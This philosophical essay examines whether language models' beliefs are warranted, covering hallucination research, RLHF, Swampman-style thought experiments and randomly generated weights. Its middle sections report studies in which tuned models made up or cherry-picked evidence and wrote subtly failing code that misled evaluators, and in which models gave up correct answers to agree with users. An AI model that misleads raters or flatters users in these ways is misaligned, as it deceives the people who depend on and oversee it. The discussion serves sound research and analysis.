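The theorem also yields an estimate of how often a base model will invent facts that follow no pattern. Suppose that a training set contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them concern someone whose birthday appears only once. By an estimate due to Alan Turing, the next such statement has about a 20% chance of concerning someone who hasn't appeared at all. The model can only guess that person's birthday. Kalai and colleagues conclude that it should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. (The facts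 seen once serve to estimate how many the model has never seen. The model need not get those same facts wrong.)

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a peer-reviewed version of this work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) add that models rarely hallucinate about countries' capitals, because each one appears repeatedly in the training text. The same prediction process can therefore produce an invented birthday and a reliable answer about Canberra, and it works equally well as a predictor of text in both cases.

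Pre-trained models are often well calibrated. In GPT-4 results that the 2025 paper reprints, the base model's probabilities for multiple-choice answers matched how often those answers were right, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning. This calibration may not show that the base model tracks truth, because it presumably depends on training text in which exam questions usually come with correct answers. In the myth example, a model that gives the myth a probability of 0.7 matches the text perfectly but is 70% confident of a falsehood.

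### Tests that reward guessing

Later training can correct some of this. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (Kalai et al.) points out that hallucinations aren't inevitable, because a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain. But most tests discourage declining. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting uncertainty.

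They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and then charging it t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 75%, a mistake costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives 2 here by mistake.) If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3,

which is above zero only if p is above 0.75. A model that is 80% sure expects to gain 0.2 points by answering, while one that is 60% sure expects to lose 0.6 and should say that it doesn't know.

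Kalai and colleagues tried such rules on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 short factual questions. They stated the rule with each question, usually as an equivalent reward for abstaining. The models abstained more often when the penalty for mistakes was larger. But at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. These were leading models in late 2025, and newer ones may judge their own uncertainty better.

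A benchmark doesn't change a model's weights, but Kalai and colleagues argue that developers use the scores to choose data, methods and models. If so, this selection favours models that give their best guess even when it is probably wrong. It rewards true answers without rewarding reliability, because wrong guesses lose no points. Some of these guesses may not be beliefs, because they don't reflect a stable disposition. When asked three times for Kalai's birthday, one model gave three different dates, all wrong.

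### Approval without accuracy

Preference tuning could correct the myth if raters knew it was false, even if most of the text repeated it, and Kalai and colleagues noted in 2025 that later training reduces common misconceptions. But raters may also like answers that confirm the user's opinion. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy.

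*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analysed comparisons that Anthropic had collected for preference tuning, describing each pair of answers by 23 features. Raters tended to prefer truthful answers, other things being equal. They also tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and this was consistently one of the best predictors of their choice. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets and found a more uneven pattern. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often came where agreement was appropriate.

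*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured approval and correctness separately, using older, smaller models. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard form of preference tuning. One model answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its answers, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer. Another wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each one. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on general preferences between chatbots and one on human judgements of similar answers. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, which is roughly how their evaluators checked programs.

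| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 18.3 points higher after |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. After tuning, the reading model cited evidence selectively or made it up, and the programming model wrote code that was harder to read and failed in ways evaluators didn't test. Three minutes is little time for such a long passage, so the results may not hold for careful raters, but they do show that ordinary preference tuning can make wrong answers more convincing.

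Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain when tuning makes a model agree more with false beliefs. In their idealised version of the method, an answer's probability after tuning is proportional to

its probability before tuning × e^(βr),

where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the tuning. Suppose that a user states a myth, and that before tuning the model agrees 30% of the time and corrects the user 70% of the time. If agreement earns one point more than correction and β is 1, tuning raises agreement to about 54%. If correction earns one point more, agreement falls to about 14%.

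Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models favour agreement or correction when a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The reward models gave agreement the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers sampled several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement with the user's mistake rose on those questions and fell on the others, so the same reward model can favour truth or falsehood depending on the question.

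The formula also implies that tuning changes little if the model is nearly certain beforehand. If the model agrees only 1% of the time before tuning when a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the same one-point advantage raises agreement only to about 2.7%. But the model must still be nearly certain after reading the user's remark, and often it isn't. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites measurements across seven model families in which a user's simple statement of opinion led models to agree with wrong beliefs 63.7% of the time on average.

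Yao and colleagues studied when in training models start to give up correct answers under pushback. After a model had answered correctly, they replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models mostly kept their answers. The released versions dropped more than half of the answers they had held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly. When the reply named a wrong answer instead, most released models gave up firmly held answers almost as readily as weakly held ones.

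Other stages of training also contribute to this, not just preference tuning. In one model family, the version trained only to imitate example answers gave way to objections most, and preference tuning reduced the problem. In another, the tendency grew at every stage of training. Later training also made the models much surer of their answers without a matching gain in accuracy, so a model can be overconfident until someone objects and then give way too easily.

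A more recent experiment suggests that approval and accuracy still diverge. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model, GPT-5.4-mini, different instructions about how to treat users. They tested its general knowledge without pressure, then its answers to other questions after a simulated user had repeatedly argued for a wrong or alternative answer.

| Instructions | General knowledge | Accuracy after repeated challenges |
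|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 53.0% | 81.9% |
| None | 54.3% | 59.6% |
| Be supportive, criticise gently | 53.6% | 44.7% |
| Put agreement first | 53.6% | 8.7% |

In a separate study, 200 people each discussed topics such as the four-day week with one of these versions. On a five-point scale, participants rated the version that put accuracy first 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust on average, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the version with no special instructions. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and ratings on different tasks, so they caution that this doesn't show that people prefer false answers. The instructions may also have changed the model's tone. But a developer who trained on such ratings would reward the less accurate version.

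The table also suggests that sycophancy affects a model's outputs more than its beliefs. All four versions had the same weights and nearly the same general knowledge, and an instruction was enough to recover many of the correct answers. A person who knows the capital of Australia may give in to an insistent dinner guest without changing her mind. If models are similar, preference tuning can make an answer wrong while leaving the underlying belief, and the process that formed it, mostly unchanged. A proper functionalist who judges beliefs should then worry less about sycophancy than someone who judges the model's outputs.

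### When a program checks the answer

If a program checks each answer, no rater's preference for agreement can influence the reward, but the answer still has to satisfy only what the program tests. In the programming half of Wen and colleagues' experiment, the reward depended on the two simplest tests, whereas a correct program had to pass all of them, about 34 on average. Training strengthened whatever helped programs pass those two tests. With a complete set of tests or a proof checker, a wrong answer is much less likely to pass.

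A right-or-wrong reward also has the same effect as a right-or-wrong exam, because a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) addresses this by having the model state its confidence and adding a Brier score, a standard penalty for confidence that doesn't match the outcome. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and s is the stated confidence, one can write such a reward as

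R = c − (s − c)².

Suppose that the model's answer has a 60% chance of being right. Its expected reward is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 if it states 100% confidence, 0.27 if it states 90%, and 0.36, the highest possible, if it states 60%. In general, a model does best by stating the true probability p that its answer is right. Its expected reward is then p², so it also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Without the extra term, the expected reward in this example is 0.6 whatever confidence the model states.

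In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, training with this kind of reward substantially improved calibration while keeping accuracy strong, both on the kinds of question used in training and on others. It did better than ordinary reinforcement learning or separate programs trained to estimate confidence. This is the best evidence that training can select for something close to reliable belief, because the training rewards a model both for being right and for recognising when it may be wrong.

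It is less clear whether the benefit extends to questions that no program can check, such as why an empire fell. Tests on new kinds of question still need known answers, so success on them is only indirect evidence about the rest. A way of working could carry over. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", whereas DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before answering, spelled the word out and found one. Checking work step by step is useful in history too, but a historian also has to weigh unreliable witnesses, and solving equations gives a model little practice at that.

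On Graham's account, warrant could carry over to a new subject even if accuracy didn't. Suppose that training on mathematics gave a reasoning process the function of reaching true conclusions, and the model then used that process to explain why an empire fell. If the process worked as it did in training, its conclusion would be warranted even if it were false, just as the brain in the vat has warranted beliefs about a ball that isn't there. This holds only if the process really is the same, and a model that writes about history in the same methodical style may be using a quite different process.

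### Truth as a means to something else

A proper functionalist can reply that it doesn't matter if training rewards something other than truth. Natural selection favoured accurate vision only because it helped animals survive and reproduce. Pumping blood is also only a means to survival, yet it is clearly the function of the heart. By the same reasoning, a process could have the function of producing true beliefs because true beliefs led to low loss or high reward.

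This reply works against the view that a trait's function must be the ultimate goal of selection. But the beliefs must still have matched a text or pleased a rater because they were true.

Truth helps explain some of what pre-training preserves. A component that adds correctly lowers the loss because the sums in the text are mostly right, and they are mostly right because their writers worked them out. The same could be said of the answer "Canberra", since people write that it is Australia's capital because it is. But the general process of learning what texts repeat also preserves popular myths, because repeating them lowers the loss too. Forming true beliefs reliably is therefore plausibly a function of the component that adds, and perhaps of states that track what careful writers know, but not of the general process.

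Children also learn most facts from what other people say, without checking them. But a child who believes that a hot stove is cold will learn otherwise when she touches it, whatever her parents say, and her ancestors also suffered for trusting the wrong people. These consequences didn't depend on what anyone said, so they could have given human trust in testimony the function of producing true beliefs. During pre-training, the only consequences a model faces come from the text.

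In preference tuning, giving a true answer is one of several ways to win approval. A rater who checks an answer in an atlas rewards it for being true, and a process that survived many such checks could have the function of forming true beliefs. A hurried rater, or one who shares the user's mistake, rewards agreement or a persuasive argument instead. Evidence from reward models suggests that both kinds of reward are common when users are mistaken. This doesn't justify attributing that function to the whole process, though some of its parts may have acquired it.

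Training on checkable rewards is the strongest case of selection for truth. If the tests are thorough, a method of solving equations persists because its solutions are right, much as good eyesight persisted because animals that saw accurately avoided predators. The method then has the function of producing correct solutions, but this doesn't automatically extend to the model's other beliefs. Its belief that Canberra is Australia's capital came mostly from pre-training, so a proper functionalist may find the model's warrant clearer for a difficult equation than for Canberra. A reliabilist counts the Canberra belief among the model's best justified, because the model almost never gets it wrong.

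## Identical networks with different histories

If Graham is right, a model's belief that Canberra is the capital of Australia can lack warrant because of what its training rewarded, even if the model is very accurate. The clearest way to test such a claim is to compare two systems that are exactly alike except in their pasts. Philosophers have argued about one such pair since 1987, when Donald Davidson introduced Swampman in *Knowing One's Own Mind*.

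In the story, Davidson is standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning strikes it. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, leaves the swamp, seems to recognise Davidson's friends, moves into his house and seems to write his articles. Davidson thinks there is a difference between them, even though nobody notices one. Swampman can't recognise anyone, because he has never met anyone. He can't mean "house" by the word "house", because he didn't learn it in a setting that would give it that meaning, and Davidson doesn't see how he could have any thoughts at all. In a note, Davidson adds that he isn't denying that an accidental or artificial object could think, and that Swampman only needs time to acquire the right causal history.

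In 1993, Sosa used the Swampman story to argue against proper functionalism. He thought it possible that Swampman would have warranted beliefs soon after his creation, if not at once. But nobody designed Swampman, and he has no ancestors, so he can't have got the design plan that proper function requires from a designer or from evolution. If his beliefs are warranted, warrant doesn't require proper function. Sosa also used an infant version, Swampbaby. She may be a harder case for proper functionalists, because she would presumably form her beliefs by growing up among real people and things, whereas Swampman starts with a lifetime of false memories.

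### What Swampman lacks at the start

Plantinga doubts that a being capable of belief could come into existence by chance. Sosa points out that this isn't clearly impossible, but Plantinga thinks that failing to see why something couldn't happen is weak evidence that it could. For example, he can't see why there couldn't be gold with an atomic weight of 14, but that is little reason to think there could be. He also argues that if such a being could arise by chance, it could arise with a design plan. His reason is that Swampman could get drunk or have a heart attack, and some part of him would then be working badly. Sosa had already said that he would no longer understand the phrase "design plan" if a design plan could arise without any kind of design.

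Graham instead accepts that Swampman starts without functions, and argues that he starts without warrant too. Davidson acquired most of his beliefs by seeing things, talking to people and reasoning, but Swampman's copies of them came from a bolt of lightning, which isn't a reliable way to form beliefs. Even if both seem to see a red ball rolling down a hill, only Davidson's experience comes from light reflected by the ball, because at the first instant no light has reached Swampman's eyes. Graham adds that, by a consensus in the philosophy of mind, Swampman has no states with definite contents at that point, so he may have no beliefs to assess.

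But Swampman's body then starts to maintain itself, and he learns by trial and error. Graham now prefers the organizational theory, which bases functions on this kind of self-maintenance. On that theory, Swampman's eyes and memory would soon have functions, so he could acquire his first cognitive functions and his first warranted beliefs at the same time. To refute Graham, a critic would have to identify a period when Swampman had warranted beliefs but his faculties had no functions. Graham thinks intuitions about such a period are, or should be, uncertain.

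### The same belief, formed in the same way

Other proper functionalists argue against the intuition itself. Boyce and Moon (*In Defense of Proper Functionalism*) trace it to the general principle that if one person's belief is warranted, then so is the belief of anyone else who forms the same belief in the same way and in similar surroundings. They try to refute this principle with a story about two infants.

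Healthy human infants believe, without learning it, that a ball still exists after it rolls behind a screen. Billy has a birth defect that makes him believe that red objects, and only red ones, cease to exist when they go out of sight. Zork is an infant of an alien species on a planet where certain red spheres really do cease to exist when an observer looks away, and his species naturally believes this. Aliens take Billy to Zork's planet, where both infants watch one of these spheres pass behind a screen. Both correctly believe that it no longer exists, and the processes in their brains are physically the same. Boyce and Moon judge that Zork's belief is warranted and Billy's isn't, because Billy is right only because his defect happens to suit the planet. If they are right, the principle is false.

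Boyce and Moon think this judgement is more trustworthy than intuitions about swamp creatures, because it draws on what everyone knows about infants. That description fits the judgement about a healthy infant and a ball, but is less accurate for the one about an abducted infant and a vanishing sphere.

Boyce and Moon also reject an earlier defence by Bergmann, who imagined a Swampwoman with a silicon brain. Bergmann suggests that whether her beliefs seem justified depends on whether we imagine her with our design plan or with that of a silicon-based species that responds differently to the same sensations. They reply that we still have the intuition about Swampman even if we firmly tell ourselves that he has no design plan.

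In *Swampman*, Tolly (2021) defends a dilemma from James Taylor. Proper functionalists who deny that Swampman has warranted beliefs contradict a common intuition. Those who grant him warrant have to broaden the idea of a design plan so that it covers him, and then the design plan explains nothing that reliability doesn't already explain. Requiring that a function benefit its owner may not help. Tolly notes that if having mostly true beliefs is itself a benefit, every reliable process provides it, so the requirement adds nothing to reliability.

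In an earlier part of Billy's story, he is still on Earth, and scientists use a laser to destroy each red ball as soon as he can't see it. According to Boyce and Moon, in *An Explanationist Defense of Proper Functionalism*, Tolly also thinks the story leaves out an important detail, which is how long this will go on. If the scientists release Billy in a week, his defect will cause many false beliefs, so a reliabilist can explain why his present belief lacks warrant. If they keep him for life, it is much less obvious that the belief lacks warrant. Boyce and Moon answer with the case of a healthy infant whom the same scientists will abduct next week and keep among lasers for life. Most of her beliefs about hidden red balls will be false, but today, at home, she knows that the ball behind the couch still exists.

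This works against anyone who measures reliability over a believer's whole future. A reliabilist could instead measure it in the believer's present surroundings. The girl's belief would then be warranted, but so would Billy's while he is in the laboratory. Many reliabilists would probably accept that result.

### Weights made by chance

A neural network allows a simpler version of the story. A model's weights are a long string of binary digits in a file, and a program that generates random digits could produce any such string. Suppose a model has 32 billion weights and each takes up 16 digits, so that the file contains 512 billion digits. The probability that a random file of that length matches it exactly is

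2^(−512,000,000,000) ≈ 10^(−154,000,000,000).

This is very unlikely to happen, but it is clearly possible. A file with those digits already exists, so we do not need to wonder whether one could exist, as Plantinga wonders about Swampman.

On the same computer and with the same random choices, the trained model and the chance-made network give the same answer to every question by the same calculation. If the trained model's activations contain a map of Australia, so do the other network's. Whether those activations represent Australia is a further question, which *Teleosemantics & Swampman* treats as a choice more than a dilemma. Swampman has a structure that looks optimised for something but no history of optimisation, and the same is true of a patch of gas that happens to spell out "1+1=2". We can base meaning on structure if we want such things to have meanings, or on history if we don't.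 If the chance-made network's states have no content, it has no beliefs and the question of warrant doesn't arise, so we will suppose that they have the same content as the trained model's.

Graham's argument about Swampman's first moments applies even more strongly to the chance-made network. When a model answers from its weights, it relies entirely on stored beliefs, and no text about Australia ever influenced this network's weights. The network can form new beliefs from an atlas page that a user pastes in, as Swampman can once light reaches his eyes. But its ability to read the page also arose by chance, so on Graham's account that ability has no function yet.

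The rest of Graham's reply applies poorly to a frozen network. Swampman acquires functions because he repairs himself and learns, and the network does neither. Its weights stay the same because a disk preserves them, and the disk would preserve weights that gave false answers just as well. Graham allows that an android such as Data in *Star Trek* could have parts with functions if it were a self-organising system with differentiated parts, but a file isn't one. So the period without functions, which Graham could dismiss in Swampman's case, lasts as long as the file does. Even after ten years of correct answers, the chance-made network's abilities would have no functions, while its trained twin's abilities might have had them from the start.

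A little more training could change this. With weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero, the weights would soon be where they are because of their effect on the loss. If training can create functions at all, a short run could give the network functions while leaving practically every answer the same.

Boyce and Moon describe a case that closely resembles the chance-made network. Gloria looks at the same clock every day and has always found it reliable. As a prank, her sister spins the hands, which by luck stop at the right time, and the clock then runs as usual. Gloria looks at it moments later and believes that it is almost noon. Boyce and Moon say that she doesn't know this. They also say that if she had first looked three hours later, she wouldn't have known that it was almost three, although by then the clock could not easily have been wrong. Only coincidence explains why her way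 of telling the time gives her the right time. They say the same of Swampman, and conclude that he has no knowledge even hours after his creation.

Boyce and Moon use "warrant" in Plantinga's sense, so their verdict is about knowledge. Gloria's belief still seems justified in a weaker sense, because the clock has a good record. Her case gives us a reason to deny that the chance-made network knows that Canberra is the capital, but it doesn't show that the network's belief is unjustified in this weaker sense. Even the verdict about knowledge may not hold. If the clock kept perfect time for ten years and the whole family set their watches by it, it would be strange to insist that none of them had ever known the time.

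### Whether use can replace training

The reason the clock is still on the wall changes over those ten years, because someone would have reset it or thrown it out had it been wrong. Similarly, a company might find the chance-made file, test it, and keep it because its answers are true. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* proposes that, for a structure to have meaning, its continued presence must have the kind of cause that gives things functions. The company's reason for keeping the file would then be relevant. If warrant works the same way, it doesn't matter how the weights first arose, provided that the right cause has kept them in existence since.

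Files even fit Garson's definition of a population better than circuits do. If a company has a thousand files and room for ten, the files depend on a common resource, and each one it keeps leaves less space for the others. The company keeps or deletes whole files, just as natural selection acts on whole animals. But animals' hearts and lungs vary separately, so over many generations selection can favour a better heart, whereas a single file has no variants. The organizational theory doesn't require variants. On that theory, a heart has its function because it helps keep this animal alive. Similarly, whatever part of the network names capitals correctly could acquire that function if users check its answers and the company keeps the network partly because they are correct.

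Being kept in use could therefore supply the missing feedback for some abilities, if the owners' decisions can stand in for an animal's self-repair. It is still uncomfortable that the network's first answer of "Canberra" would have no warrant and the same answer a year later would have it, although nothing inside the network had changed, whereas Swampman changes as he learns. A copy that survived only because nobody had cleared the disk would also lack the warrant that an identical copy gained by being kept for its accuracy.

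Tolly mentions a simpler explanation of why a new ability might not give knowledge at once. A reliabilist could say that a process confers warrant only after it has built up a good enough track record in the believer's actual experience. The network made by chance would meet this requirement after enough correct answers, whatever the company's reasons for keeping it.

### Copies, students and outdated models

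Weights produced by chance will never occur in practice, but systems that give the same answers despite different histories are common. A company can run many copies of one model file. Developers also use distillation, which trains a "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher" model.

A model can also learn true answers from raters who don't care about truth. Suppose a model is undecided about the capitals of Australia, Canada and Turkey, and developers tune it on raters' choices between each country's best-known city and its capital. The raters know no geography but like surprising answers, so they prefer Canberra to Sydney, Ottawa to Toronto and Ankara to Istanbul. After tuning, the model names all three capitals correctly, and it was already right about other countries.

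The table gives verdicts on the belief that Canberra is the capital of Australia. For the outdated model, the belief is instead that a certain politician leads her country, though she has since left office. The verdicts rest on the assumption that all these systems have beliefs. Process reliabilism here covers only the calculation from question to answer, while the historical account also covers how the system acquired the belief. The etiological column follows Graham and the design-based column follows Plantinga's four conditions. The version of evidentialism used here allows a model's other stored beliefs to count as evidence.

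| System | Process reliabilism | Historical account | Etiological proper function | Design-based proper function | Evidentialism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trained model | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Probably | Yes |
| Chance-made network | Yes, if its past is fixed | No | Not at first | No | Yes |
| File copy | Yes | Yes | Same as the original | Same as the original | Yes |
| Student model | Yes | Yes, if its teacher was a good source | Doubtful | Probably | Yes, if it has supporting beliefs |
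| Accurate model rewarded only for approval | Yes, if its past is fixed | No | No | No | Yes |
| Outdated model | No | No | Same as when training ended | No | Yes, unless it knows the date |
| Model with a true implanted fact | Yes, if its past is fixed | No | No | No | Yes |

On an etiological account, it is doubtful that the ordinary model's beliefs are justified, because pre-training rewards likely text and preserves only some features because they lead to truth. The model has a better case on a design-based account, because its developers want the whole system to answer truthfully, even though nobody planned its parts.

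**The chance-made network.** A reliabilist who counts possible uses as well as actual ones has to decide whether to include uses in which the past was different. Boyce and Moon draw this distinction for Gloria's clock at three o'clock. Given everything that had happened by then, the clock couldn't easily have been wrong, but her sister could easily have spun the hands a little harder, which would have made it wrong. If different pasts count, the network's belief isn't justified, because nearly every random file would have given nonsense. The table keeps the past fixed because a reliabilist who lets it vary has already adopted a kind of historical account.

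For the design-based column, a company can give the file a purpose by using it to answer questions, but that doesn't give it a design plan. Using a stone as a paperweight gives it a purpose, but there is still no proper or improper way for its insides to work. Plantinga could reply that a design plan might arise by chance, but he would then face Tolly's dilemma.

Graham requires that a believer acquire a belief-forming process in a way that gives the process a function for that believer. If a surgeon grafted an alien's organ onto your brain, the organ might have the function of forming true beliefs for the alien but not for you. A file copy of a trained network is more like an offspring than a grafted organ, because nobody has attached it to an existing mind. Offspring inherit functions from their ancestors on even the strictest theories of selection, so the fact that the copy never went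 through training doesn't show that its abilities have no functions. The copy also differs from the chance-made network because it answers "Canberra" only because the original does, and would have answered "Sydney" if the original had.

Suppose the teacher model is right about 96% of capitals and the student model reproduces 98% of its answers. Even if every departure is a mistake, the student is right about 94% of the time, which is enough for a reliabilist. On a historical account, the student learns from its teacher as a reader learns from a newspaper, and the hard case is a student whose teacher is the chance-made network. If the developers chose that network blindly, the student learned from a source that was right by coincidence. If they tested it first and would have rejected a teacher that got capitals wrong, it is no accident that the student learned truths, so its belief could be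 justified even though its teacher's never was.

The etiological verdict on the student is as doubtful as the verdict on the ordinary model, because training rewards the student for matching the teacher's mistakes as well as its true answers. An evidentialist should also check whether the student learned more than a list of capitals. If none of its other beliefs support the answer "Canberra", it has much less evidence than its teacher.

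The model rewarded for approval learned its answer from raters who preferred surprising ones. That preference is not a reliable guide to capitals, so a historical theorist should deny that the model's belief is justified. On Graham's account, the answer persisted because it surprised people, and its truth played no part. Both verdicts would change if the raters had looked up the capitals before choosing.

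The design-based "No" is easier to dispute. If the developers wanted only approval, their plan didn't aim at truth, and if they took these raters' approval as a sign of truth, it was a bad plan. But Boyce and Moon recount a case of Feldman's in which two scientists build a creature called Igor so badly that he generalises from a single example. A brain lesion then makes him look for more examples before drawing a conclusion. Feldman sees no reason to think Igor's conclusions lack warrant merely because he isn't working as designed. Anyone who agrees should hesitate to count a bad plan against an accurate model.

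Suppose a model is right about 95% of national leaders when training ends, and a fifth of countries change their leader each year. Its accuracy falls to 76% after one year, 61% after two and 49% after three. If it started at 99% on capitals and one country in 500 moved its capital each year, it would still be right about 97% of them after ten years. If justification requires 80% accuracy, the model's beliefs about leaders become unjustified within a year, while its beliefs about capitals stay justified for decades. It seems wrong for a reliabilist to appeal instead to the model's accuracy at the end of training, because a clock that stopped last week was reliable until then, but that doesn't justify trusting the time it shows today.

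A historical theorist can approve of how the model learned who was in office but still object to how long it has kept the belief. Goldman requires memory to be conditionally reliable, but after three years only about half of the initially true beliefs about leaders are still true.

Graham's account gives a different result because he distinguishes five grades of warrant. The lowest requires only normal functioning, and the second adds normal conditions. The third adds that the belief be true as a result, the fourth that it could not easily have been false, and the fifth that it be true in every possible case where the believer forms it that way. An outdated model works as it did in training, but the conditions have changed. If its belief had the lowest grade of warrant when training ended, the belief still has that grade. Plantinga requires suitable conditions for warrant, so the belief doesn't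 meet his standard.

For an evidentialist, whether an outdated belief is justified depends on the believer's evidence that time has passed. A castaway who knows he has been on an island for ten years has good reason to doubt that the same president is in office. A model has similar evidence if its prompt gives today's date and it knows roughly when its training ended. Without that information, the model's belief that the same president is in office fits its evidence, so an evidentialist would count it as justified.

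**The implanted fact.** Suppose researchers pick a city at random, happen to pick Canberra, and train a model to believe that it is Australia's capital. The claim's truth doesn't help explain why the model learned it. The researchers also intend the model to believe the claim whether or not it is true, so they aren't aiming at truth. The reliabilist "Yes" assumes that the model is right about other capitals and that we measure its reliability by those answers, not by what it would have said about Australia if the researchers had picked Melbourne.

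The evidentialist column is the most generous, and Plantinga would say too generous. Plantinga describes a psychiatric patient who believed that he had invented "rotational reproduction", which involved spinning women from ropes, and that it had populated Chicago. These beliefs might have fitted everything he seemed to remember, but they had hardly any warrant. Plantinga also warns against counting a felt inclination to believe something as evidence for it, because everyone who believes a claim has that inclination. The closest equivalent in a network is the high probability it assigns to "Canberra". If that counted as evidence, every confident answer would have some support, so the table relies on the model's other beliefs instead.

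### Whether systems that answer alike can differ in warrant

The trained model and the chance-made network answer every question alike, but philosophers disagree about whether their warrant can differ. An evidentialist has to say that it can't if the two systems are in the same internal state. A reliabilist who keeps the past fixed and measures both systems in the same surroundings has to agree. Historical theorists and proper functionalists think it can.

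Their best argument is that two systems can give the same correct answers but differ in why those answers are correct. Australia's parliament met in Melbourne until 1927. If it had stayed there, atlases and websites would list Melbourne as the capital, and the trained model would answer "Melbourne". The chance-made network, built from the same random digits, would still answer "Canberra". The trained model's answer therefore depends on the facts about Australia, while the chance-made network is right only by luck. If warrant is a good route to truth, as Graham describes it, then the chance-made network lacks warrant even though its answer is true.

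The best argument on the other side is that the two networks differ only in their past. If parliament moved back to Melbourne tomorrow, both would still answer "Canberra". They are equally likely to be right about the next question and equally good at using new evidence. No test of either network could show which history it had.

People care where a belief came from, even when they can't detect any difference in the believer. If two students hand in the same correct answers, but one worked them out and the other guessed, only the first deserves credit for understanding the subject. However, the student who guessed will probably also do badly in the next exam. Someone who relies on tabloids will likewise be wrong about many other things. In ordinary life, a belief's origin nearly always tells us something about what the believer will get right later, but it can't do so for the two networks,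 because they are identical. The feeling that the chance-made network's belief must be worse may therefore be a habit from cases where the origin is useful evidence.

That explanation is more convincing for justification than for knowledge. It is natural to say that the chance-made network doesn't know which city is the capital, for the same reason that Gloria doesn't know the time just after the prank. It is much harder to say what is wrong with basing its next answer on that belief, since the trained model would have to give the same answer.

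## Training history as a reason to trust or doubt

Someone who thinks the trained model and the chance-made network have equally justified beliefs can still want to know which is which. If all they know about a file of weights is that a program generated it at random, they should expect nonsense from it. If they learn that a company trained it on encyclopaedias, they should expect it to be right about most capital cities. A system's history can therefore be evidence of what it will get right, as a thermometer's calibration certificate is, even if that history plays no part in justifying its beliefs.

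History can also be evidence against a belief. People use it this way when they tell someone, "You only think that because of how you were brought up."

### Oxford and Harvard

Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, discusses a case that the philosopher G. A. Cohen described from his own life. In 1961 Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, while those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. (The distinction is between sentences that are true by their meaning alone, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and sentences whose truth also depends on the world.) Cohen accepted the distinction, and it disturbed him to think that he might have rejected it if he had gone to Harvard. One can set out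 the worry as an argument:

1. Cohen accepts the distinction because he studied at Oxford.
2. Studying at Oxford is not evidence for the distinction.
3. If someone holds a belief because of something that is not evidence for it, the belief is unjustified.
4. Therefore Cohen's belief is unjustified.

Vavova calls a factor of this kind an irrelevant influence, meaning that it has affected a belief but doesn't bear on whether the belief is true. The third premise is too strong, because families, schools and chance meetings have influenced nearly everything people believe. Ronald Dworkin went to the other extreme, holding that people with good reasons for a belief can simply count themselves lucky that their upbringing led them to it. But someone who learns that a hypnotist made them believe that Portland is the capital of Maine should start to doubt it, even though the hypnosis gave them no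 evidence about Maine.

Roger White thinks Cohen is really troubled by disagreement. He imagines that Harvard has no graduate students, but that Cohen has good reason to think any it took would reject the distinction. White grants that this should worry Cohen, but thinks the best explanations of that worry depend on disagreement between intelligent, well-informed people. Vavova replies that the worry can arise even when nobody disagrees. If a dictator had brainwashed everyone into the same belief, the lack of dissent would not reassure someone who found out.

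Her own proposal starts from an imaginary experiment. You watch a short video, read some data and become convinced that pet therapy helps chronically ill elderly patients. The experimenters then tell you that half of the participants saw a video with hidden cues that made them misread the data, but they won't say which half. You have to judge how likely you are to be mistaken without relying on your belief or your arguments for it, so you can't reasonably argue that because pet therapy works, you must have seen the video without the cues. If that independent judgement gives you good reason to think you are mistaken, you should revise your confidence to match.

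This principle does not require anyone to have independent grounds for thinking they are not mistaken. White is suspicious of that stronger requirement because it leads to general scepticism, and Vavova agrees that it is excessive. The experimenter, like anyone, might also have seen hidden cues at some point, but has no particular reason to think so.

On this view, Cohen should have lost confidence. He had regarded the two universities as equally good places to learn philosophy, and he still did after his years at Oxford. If there is a fact about the distinction, one group was wrong, and he had no reason independent of the dispute to think it was the Harvard group. He would have had such a reason if he had known, say, that Harvard's leading philosopher was so charismatic that students there were unusually likely to copy their teachers.

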